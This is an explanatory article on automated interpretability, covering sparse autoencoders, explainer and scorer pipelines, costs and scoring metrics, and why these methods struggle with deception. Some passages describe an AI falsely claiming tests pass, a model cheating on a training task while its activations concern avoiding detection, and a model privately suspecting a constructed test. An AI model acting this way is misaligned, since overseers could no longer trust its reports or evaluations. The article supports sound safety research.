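# Automated explanation of neurons and features, and why it falls short for complex behaviour such as deception

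## What is being explained, and why the work is automated

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in words, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its output. The descriptions are short ("names of months", "errors in computer code"), and a language model usually grades them in a separate step. The method works well for parts that respond to particular words or topics. It works much less well for complicated behaviour such as deception, partly because of the kind of object it describes.

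### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In the models covered by *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of interpretability tools for the Qwen models, the list has 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each token separately. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes at one token. Because of the attention heads, the activation at the last word of a conversation can depend on the first line. The model under study is called the subject model.

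A neuron is one built-in unit of the subject model, and it has a single activation value at each token. Researchers at first hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing, which would have let them interpret a model one neuron at a time (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so a short description can fit them only by listing those things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

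The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Any one neuron is then part of many combinations. This works because few concepts are relevant at any given token, so the combinations rarely interfere with each other.

Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and face four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss (the quantity that training reduces) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.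 Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

### Sparse autoencoders and features

If the meaningful units are combinations of neurons, or more generally directions in the space of activations, then one can search for the directions themselves. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from one place in the subject model. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write the halves as

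$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ hold the numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction, and most of the literature calls such a learned direction a feature. The entry $f_i$ gives the strength of feature $i$ at the token in question. (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer the word "latent", to keep the learned direction apart from whatever concept the subject model really uses. The distinction is worth remembering even where the word is not in use.)

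A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and an SAE with eight features reads them. At the token "March" in "The contract ends in March", the neurons have the values (3.9, 5.1, 1.6, 0.5). The encoder returns zero for five of the features and a positive number for the other three: 5 for month names, 2 for legal agreements and 1 for words that follow "in". With the offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at zero, the decoder adds up the three directions in those proportions:

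$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0,\,0) + 2\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 1\,(0.8,\,0,\,0,\,0.6) = (3.8,\,5.2,\,1.6,\,0.6).$$

The result is within 0.1 of each neuron's true value. The second neuron gets 4.0 of its total from the feature for months and 1.2 from the separate feature for legal agreements. Someone who recorded only that neuron would find it active on "March" in a diary and on "lessee" in a lease, and would call it polysemantic.

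Training has to balance accuracy against brevity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimise the average over many tokens of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total amount of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much error is worth accepting for a shorter sum. In their SAEs, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, out of a million or more.

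This procedure does not specify which features the SAE should learn, so the features have numbers but no names. The feature that Templeton and colleagues made famous is number 31,164,353 in their largest SAE. People named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature only after reading the texts on which it was active.

Features seem easier to name than neurons. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from their smallest SAE. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had activity that correlated with the feature's at more than 0.3, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered the neurons. When they then inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 features and 100 neurons also suggested that features are easier to name, but it relied on the kind of pipeline whose reliability is in question.

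The list of features can differ from what the model actually represents. The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of the model's true structure as a separate matter that needs its own evidence. The list also has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough on request, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million features. Concepts that were rare in the training text were the most likely to lack a feature. A feature for a particular form of dishonesty could also be missing, and no explainer can describe a feature that the SAE never learned.

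### The size of the labelling task

Labelling even one feature accurately takes work. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature as errors in code only after testing it on several kinds of input. They first found it active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program, which also fit the label "typos". But the feature was inactive on misspelled English prose, and active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They did not claim that it covered every kind of code error.

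Kim and colleagues put the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features. At five minutes per feature, which is much less care than the code feature received, one person working full-time would need about eight months for the smallest SAE and about eleven years for the largest. Each SAE reads only one place in the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the smallest common size on each of a model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 features. The widest SAEs that *Qwen-Scope* offers for its 27-billion-parameter model have about 80,000 features on each of 64 layers, or more than five million in all. In 2024, Google DeepMind released over 400 SAEs for two models, with more than 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. At five minutes each, those would take one person about 1,250 years.

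The number of features to explain has kept growing. The successor suite from McDougall and colleagues covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models and includes SAEs of up to a million features. The team released it even though, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Studies that rely on human inspection usually sample around a hundred features, Kim and colleagues note, which gives little information about any particular feature outside the sample.

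Neurons posed the same problem before SAEs were common, and automated explanation dates from that period. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Most of the explanations scored poorly. Researchers later used almost the same procedure to explain features.

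Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the automated process in three steps. First, they run a large body of text through the subject model and its SAE and record where each feature is active. Then, for each feature, they show a few dozen short excerpts containing tokens on which it is active to a language model called the explainer, which writes a description of what the excerpts have in common. Last, another call to a language model, the scorer, uses that description to predict which new pieces of text activate the feature, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct. They put the cost of the explanations at $200 per million features. Public databases such as Neuronpedia display the descriptions as labels next to the excerpts. Since there is no known correct description of a feature to check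 a label against, the label is a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, and the score is a test of it.

### Month names and lies

Month names suit this procedure very well. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a unit in an SAE as a month unit if it is active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name in a large text collection and on fewer than 1% of tokens in general. Applying this test takes a list of the twelve month names and some care with "May", which is also a common verb. An explainer can recognise a month unit from a handful of excerpts, because the few words around "March" are enough to tell that it is a month name.

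Suppose an AI system working on someone's software writes, "I have run all the tests and they pass." The sentence is true if the system ran the tests and they passed. Roughly, it is an honest mistake if the system misread the results, and a lie if the system read them as a failure but wrote the sentence so that the user would accept the work. The thirty words on either side could be the same in all three cases. The difference lies in whether an error message appeared much earlier in the conversation, how the system interpreted it, and what the system was trying to achieve. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker knew and wanted, and a short excerpt may not show either.

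The information could still be inside the model. Attention heads carry information forward from earlier tokens, so a feature that is active at the word "pass" might well depend on the error message. But an explainer given only the nearby words would probably label that feature "statements about software tests", which would fit every excerpt but miss any dependence on the error message. The method could therefore fail to find deception for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. The feature may not exist, or it may exist under the wrong description. The central question about the method is how far it can explain behaviour of this kind and, where it fails, which step is responsible.

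People want explanations of deception, despite the difficulty, because it is hard to detect from outputs. A model that successfully conceals something produces the same text as a model with nothing to conceal. In 2023, OpenAI gave as a reason for interpretability research that it might be hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it engages in deception. Barez and colleagues list intentions hidden from outputs, including deception, among the cases where studying a model's internals is most needed.

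Some cases already fit this worry. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a different technique, which turns a single activation into a passage of text, and reports a training task on which the model Claude Mythos Preview cheated. The text decoded from its activations was about how to avoid detection. In a separate simulated test, a Claude model had the chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined and wrote nothing to suggest it doubted the scenario, but the decoded text included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic warns that such passages can be wrong, and looks for independent evidence before relying on them. If they are right, an evaluator who had only the transcript would have accepted the model's restraint as genuine, unaware that it suspected the scenario was constructed.

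Templeton and colleagues found several SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet that relate to lying and deception. They cautioned against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. For example, a model processing a novel about a swindler needs some way to represent swindling. A feature that is active on those pages could get the label "deception", and a good score for it, even if it is never active when the model itself misleads someone.

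## From activations to a written explanation

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, and to do this they had to turn each neuron's behaviour into text that GPT-4 could read. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) describes the steps. The OpenAI team took 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts that contained its highest activations.

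GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list in which each line contained one token, a tab and the token's activation. According to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the team first rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10, so a token at half the neuron's maximum would appear with a 5. The prompt also contained instructions and a few worked examples, and GPT-4 had to answer with a short description of what the neuron responded to.

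The team found that using more than five excerpts hardly helped, and that adding excerpts with weaker activations lowered the scores. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the OpenAI data, reports both findings and adds that the explanations tended to be too broad. That error is easy to make when the excerpts are chosen for strong activation. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 was active on "together", but only after "get". The explanation "the word 'together'" would fit all five of its top excerpts. An excerpt with "together" in another phrase would have ruled that explanation out, but GPT-4 would have received one only by chance, because the neuron is inactive there.

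The layout of the evidence mattered too, at least for weaker explainers. OpenAI's list of pairs takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone, and it is hard for a person to read. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler layouts, such as the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens. Five of the researchers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average rating rose from 3.5 for OpenAI's layout to 4.3 for the plain excerpt with a list. With GPT-4, both layouts averaged about 4.4. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives an example. Given OpenAI's layout, GPT-3.5 described one neuron as responding to words about financial markets and economic conditions, an explanation rated 1.4. Given the simpler layout, it described the same neuron as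 responding to the preposition "to", which was rated 4.8.

### Collecting the evidence

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI released an open-source pipeline for explaining SAE features. Paulo and colleagues developed it further, and it is now a software library called Delphi. The pipeline follows the same plan as OpenAI's but carries out nearly every step differently.

Delphi records activations on a sample of 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text. The subject model processes the sample in about 39,000 separate batches of 256 tokens, so no recorded activation can depend on anything more than 255 tokens earlier.

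Even 10 million tokens are too few for many features. Paulo and colleagues used SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the model Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active in the sample, and 30% were active at most 200 times. This is partly because the batches were only 256 tokens long. With batches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, only 5% were never active. The choice of text also matters. On a sample from the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% were never active, even with 256-token batches.

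An explainer can only describe the activations that the chosen text produces. Choi and colleagues, who explained the neurons of a chat model, therefore added a million chat conversations to their web text. This seems important for deception, because ordinary web pages would probably contain few good excerpts for a feature that is active only when an assistant misleads its user, and those few might be about something else.

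For each feature, Delphi then selects 40 unconnected excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens at any position. The excerpts total 1,280 tokens, or roughly 950 English words. OpenAI used five excerpts of 64 tokens, or 320 in total, so Delphi's explainer gets four times as much text, but in pieces half as long. Paulo and colleagues expected this approach to work poorly for features that depend on longer stretches of text, and left those for later work.

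### The prompt

The explainer in their main experiments was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It receives each excerpt as ordinary text, with double angle brackets around the active tokens. A list below the excerpt gives each of those tokens and its activation strength. One of the worked examples in the prompt has three excerpts, in which the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". In the first, the strengths are 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon". The sample explanation for the three excerpts is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

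Under the instructions, the explainer must write one short description of what the marked text has in common. It need not mention uninformative excerpts, and it must not list several possible interpretations. These rules are sensible for producing a readable label, but they remove information. If eight of the 40 excerpts don't fit the pattern, the explainer can leave them out. If two hypotheses fit about equally well, it has to choose one, and readers can't tell from the label that there was a close alternative.

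Choi and colleagues show how much can depend on that choice. They had an explainer write several descriptions of each neuron, varying the number of excerpts and the worked example, and scored them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on excerpts in English, Russian and Italian with no common topic. One description attributed this to technical information or official documentation, and another to stability, reliability and quality. These scored 0.01 and 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match with the real activations. A third description listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86, so the neuron was apparently responding to spelling. A pipeline that generates only one description per neuron could have stored any of the three. For their public database, Choi and colleagues generated 25 per neuron and kept the best.

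Most other changes to the prompt made little difference in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. They measured how well a scorer could use each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in an excerpt were really the active ones. A random explanation had a median score of 0.51, and the standard set-up got 0.76. Showing 10 excerpts instead of 40 lowered the score to 0.73, and showing 60 gave 0.75. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the score by 0.01, and having the explainer reason step by step didn't change it. A much smaller explainer, with 8 billion parameters, got 0.70, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0.75, as did a human on a smaller set of features. It seems that beyond a certain point, at least on this test, the main limits were the choice of evidence and the features themselves rather than the explainer's ability.

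### Which excerpts to show

A common feature may be active in thousands of places, so someone has to decide which 40 excerpts represent it. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing:

- take the excerpts with the strongest activations, as OpenAI did;
- draw at random from all the excerpts in which the feature is active;
- sort those excerpts by strength into ten equal groups and draw evenly from each, much as Bricken and colleagues had done in 2023.

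The median scores were 0.73 for the strongest excerpts, 0.76 for random ones and 0.77 for the even draw. The last two are unsurprisingly close, since each group holds a tenth of the excerpts and 40 random draws will include about four from each.

Explanations based on the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly tend to be specific but too narrow. For one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, these excerpts led the explainer to "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects one thing from another. Excerpts drawn from the whole range of activation strengths produced a longer and odder description, which covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. This description scored higher, 0.95 against 0.80, because the feature was also active on those other words, only less strongly.

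Drawing excerpts from the whole range of activations can also hide the pattern. For a feature in layer 32, the explainer gave a clear description when shown the strongest excerpts. It described food, or events with food, often with a mention of leftovers, and this scored 0.89. When shown a random sample, it produced "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession", along with similar statements. That description would fit almost any English sentence, and it scored 0.57, not much better than a random explanation. Paulo and colleagues warn of such vagueness when discussing excerpts drawn evenly across the range, but their example comes from a random sample, so both methods can evidently produce it. A likely cause is that weak activations often have less to do with what the feature mainly represents, as EleutherAI had noted in the first version.

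OpenAI's team found that weaker activations made explanations worse, but it tested its explanations on different excerpts from those used by Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active excerpts, ten from each strength group, and 100 inactive ones. In each case, the best explanations came from the kind of excerpt that the test contained, as EleutherAI acknowledged about its own result. The comparison therefore shows that a label based on the strongest excerpts is a poor guide to what a weak activation means, not that random sampling is better in general. This can matter in practice. Choi and colleagues, who used only the strongest excerpts, sometimes found that the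 behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity.

### One feature from excerpts to sentence

Paulo and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a real feature, using shortened excerpts. The record of activations includes these fragments:

- "will return to about its"
- "will contractively return"
- "and a return of responsibility"
- "want to quickly circle back"
- "were forced to retreat"

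A person would probably say they are all about going back. The word "return" appears in only three of the five, so the feature can't be specific to that word. It also isn't limited to physical movement, since one of them is about responsibility.

The explainer's answer was "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a note that these often indicate "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". This contains the right idea but is broader than the evidence supports. For example, "She walked across the road" has a verb and a preposition of directional movement, but it doesn't describe a return. The more specific part of the explanation comes second and is weakened by "often". The explanation also gets the grammar slightly wrong, because "return" in "a return of responsibility" is a noun.

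A scorer might do quite well even with such a loose description, because most random text has nothing to do with movement or change.

### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

The sentence about return and reversal describes the text on which the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the text that follows. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in its method in 2023. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. An explanation based only on the excerpts would be "full stops" in both cases. Huang and colleagues later tested OpenAI's explanations by changing the neurons' activations, and found little or no evidence that even the neurons with the best-scoring explanations had the expected effect on the model's output.

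Some features are simple to describe only by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues call these output features, and give the example of a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. When they raised its activation, the model wrote words associated with reputation. The only simple description of the text on which the feature is active is that a word to do with reputation is likely to come next. It might be active at the end of "The scandal had badly damaged the firm's". An explainer would get excerpts with brackets around "'s" in one, "her" in another and "a" in a third, and would have to infer what was likely to come next in each.

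EleutherAI had found a similar case in Pythia, a small open model. One feature was active on function words and punctuation, and the explainer found no pattern in the excerpts. EleutherAI had also given it a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next. The list included "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer changed its explanation to pronouns for a female subject.

Paulo and colleagues give two reasons for describing such features by their effects. First, this could remain feasible as models improve. To explain a feature from its inputs, the explainer has to work out, at least roughly, how the subject model computed it, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable. The feature's effect on the output might still be simple. Second, someone who wants to steer a model needs to know what the feature causes, and a pattern in the excerpts is only a correlation.

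The promoted tokens are cheap to find. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding matrix, to get one number for every token in its vocabulary. A higher number makes that token more likely to come next. The direction $v$ of a feature in the residual stream has the same length as the residual stream itself, so it can go through the same calculation:

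$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to the ones it suppresses.

In a toy model whose residual stream has only four numbers, and ignoring the rescaling, the feature for month names might have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the row of $W_U$ for the token "2024" is (2, 1, 0, 0), its entry in $w$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the row for "tenant" is (0, 0, 3, 1), its entry is 0. This feature is active on months and promotes years, but a label based on excerpts would mention only the months.

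Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how much this evidence adds. They call the calculation above VocabProj and give the explainer the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. Their second method, TokenChange, measures the effect experimentally by running 32 random prompts through the model, running them again with the feature held at a high value, and listing the tokens whose numbers changed most on average.

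One of their features shows why both sides are useful. It was active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promoted words to do with war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers have the subject model continue openings such as "I think" while they hold the feature at a raised or lowered value, then do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model reads the description and the three sets of texts, and has to pick the set produced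 with the described feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages of descriptions that passed were as follows.

| Evidence given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts with the strongest activations | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Tokens from VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| Tokens from TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 |
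| All three kinds in one prompt | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Three separate descriptions, joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 |

Promoted tokens are much worse than excerpts for predicting where this kind of feature is active. Their advantage on the output test is smaller than one might expect, and it varies between models. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj scored 56.5% and excerpts scored 49.2%. In GPT-2's residual stream, excerpts were level with both methods or slightly ahead, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that results for such a small model are noisy.

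The more consistent finding is that combining the evidence helps. In GPT-2, giving the explainer all three kinds raised the pass rate on the input test from 44% to 60%, even though that test doesn't measure the feature's effects. The researchers suggest that part of the gain may come from longer descriptions, which give the model that writes the test sentences more chances to use a word that activates the feature. EleutherAI had found no significant gain from adding promoted tokens, and thought that the extra information distracted the explainer. But it used a different explainer, and its scores measured only how well an explanation identifies text that activates the feature.

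Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, choosing only features for which both descriptions had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23%, the promoted tokens pointed to a more general version of the concept in the excerpts, and in another 23% the two descriptions covered complementary aspects. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So more than half of the labels based on excerpts would have left something out, even though they had passed both tests.

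Promoted tokens can also help with features that have no excerpts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as never active and used the promoted tokens to build up to 1,600 trial inputs for each. They activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the features that activated needed only a single token after the marker that opens a text. This proves that those features can be active, but it is weaker evidence about when they would be active in ordinary use.

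VocabProj can only describe effects that show up as a recognisable set of words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give features that track a token's position in the text as an example of what it misses. It also works less well in early layers, where much of a feature's effect passes through later computation. A feature that inclined a model to mislead people could be hard to recognise for both reasons. It might lead to "pass" in a report on software tests and to "available" in a sales pitch, and no list of promoted tokens would show what these have in common.

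Labels in public databases now come from several of these methods. Neuronpedia, which in 2026 offers a search over more than 50 million features and similar directions, displays the promoted tokens next to the excerpts. One of its explainers, *np_max-act-logits*, receives 24 tokens around each feature's strongest activations and the ten tokens the feature promotes most, imitating a method used at Anthropic. Another, *oai_token-act-pair*, uses OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers, now with newer models as the explainer. Two labels on the same site may therefore rest on quite different evidence, so it helps to check which method produced a label before relying on it.

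### What it costs

Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features costs $200. Earlier work was much more expensive. Lee and colleagues paid about $200 in total to have GPT-4 explain 1,000 neurons with each of five prompt layouts, which is roughly $40,000 per million explanations.

Scoring explanations cost more than writing them. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring the 1.5 million features of a set of GPT-2 SAEs would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that month's prices, writing explanations for a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3,400, while scoring them with OpenAI's method, which predicts an activation for every token, cost $96,000. Most of the saving therefore came from cheaper scoring. Choi and colleagues' approach, which generates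 many candidate descriptions for each neuron, cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $46,000 per million.

These figures exclude the computation needed to collect the activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing all the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B from excerpts takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and nearly 400 times as much as TokenChange, even with a sample of only 3.2 million tokens.

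The price also depends on how much text the explainer has to read. At 1,280 tokens per feature, the evidence for a million features comes to 1.28 billion tokens. Forty excerpts at the full 256-token length of Delphi's batches would multiply that by eight. Paulo and colleagues kept their excerpts short partly because, with longer ones, they would have had to either show fewer or pay for a much more powerful explainer.

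## How an explanation is scored

A score measures how well an explanation predicts something the explainer has not seen. In the oldest method, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. In later methods, it gives a yes-or-no answer for each excerpt, or judges text that the subject model wrote while researchers changed the feature. The same explanation can score very well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

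### Predicting every activation

OpenAI scored its 2023 explanations by simulation. GPT-4 received an explanation and an excerpt without its activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the true activations $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}},$$

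where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the explanation is "names of months" and the excerpt is "She may leave in early March". The true and predicted activations might be as follows.

| Token | True | Predicted | True minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
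|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| may | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| leave | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| in | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| early | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| March | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 |

The true and predicted values both average 2. The products of their differences from 2 add up to 56, and the squared differences add up to 80 for the true values and 56 for the predictions. The score is therefore 56 / √(80 × 56), or about 0.84. Most of the missing 0.16 is due to the verb "may", which the scorer partly treated as a month. If it had predicted 0 there, the score would have been 0.98, and if it had predicted 8, 0.58. Correlation ignores scale, so halving every prediction would still give 0.84.

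OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It reported that over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues give the number as about 1,700, or 0.6%. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity, and added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the OpenAI work by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives the average score for all neurons in one layer as only 0.147. When OpenAI searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, instead of scoring individual neurons, the average rose to 0.718, though the search used the score itself as its target.

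Even a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the ten test excerpts contained the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI included these because neurons are rarely active, so ten random excerpts might contain no activity at all. But this makes the test lenient towards explanations that are too broad. Recall and precision help to show why. Recall is the share of the active text that an explanation covers, and precision is the share of the covered text on which the neuron is active.

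Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the explanation has perfect recall and 50% precision. Its simulation score can fall only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.05%, so this half-wrong explanation would almost always get a perfect score. They then tested 300 real explanations that had scored at least 0.8, using sentences written to fit each explanation and text on which the neuron was active. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50.

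Correlation can miss an overly broad description because of how the inputs were sampled, rather than because of the formula itself. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 measures by taking a correct description of a unit and randomly doubling the number of inputs it covers. With a usable measure, the score should drop noticeably. The correlation score did so for 99.9% of units on an ordinary sample, but for only 60% when half the sample consisted of top activations.

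### OpenAI's check on its own score

Correlation treats every error of a given size alike, whether or not it would matter to the subject model. OpenAI therefore compared it with a more expensive test called ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. The team ran GPT-2 XL on a text and recorded its probabilities for the next token at each position. They ran it again with the neuron's activations replaced by GPT-4's predictions, and a third time with the neuron held at its average value. The score is

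$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{s}(x)\,\|\,m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\mu}(x)\,\|\,m(x))\big]},$$

where $m(x)$ is the normal output on text $x$, $m_s(x)$ the output with the predicted activations and $m_\mu(x)$ the output with the average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are identical. If the predictions shift the output by 0.002 and the average shifts it by 0.010, the score is 0.8.

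The team found that correlation was a reasonable stand-in for this test, and mostly used correlation because it takes less compute. Since GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and made the predictions, the explanations could have worked as a kind of code that GPT-4 could use but a person couldn't read. To rule this out, the team checked that people also preferred the explanations with higher scores. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) recommends using a different model for each step, since a single model could misunderstand a concept in the same way both times and still give the explanation a high score.

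Ablation scoring uses the model's output, but it still tests a claim about where the neuron is active. With the explanation "full stops", GPT-4 could predict a full-stop neuron's activations perfectly and get a score of 1, even though the explanation leaves out how the neuron affects the model's prediction of the next word.

### Explanations as yes/no classifiers

Paulo and colleagues argue that SAE features need a different kind of test. Each feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of the relevant excerpts, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero values. Predicting the feature's average active value whenever it is active, and zero otherwise, could capture most of that variation without distinguishing strong activations from weak ones. They therefore treat an explanation as a yes/no classifier and score how well it separates active excerpts from inactive ones.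 Simulation usually concentrates on the active excerpts.

A yes/no test gives a barely active excerpt the same weight as the strongest. Paulo and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing test excerpts evenly from ten levels of activation strength, which also lets them see at which levels an explanation stops working. There is some evidence that the lower levels matter. Oikarinen and Weng found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the 0.2% of images that activate a neuron most account on average for only about 1.5% of its effect on the output. This figure may not apply to SAE features, because ResNet-50 is a different kind of network and its neurons are active far more often.

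The simplest yes/no test is detection. The scorer reads the explanation and five whole excerpts in random order, with nothing marked, and answers 1 or 0 for each. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) writes the score as

$$DS = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(c) = y(c)\},$$

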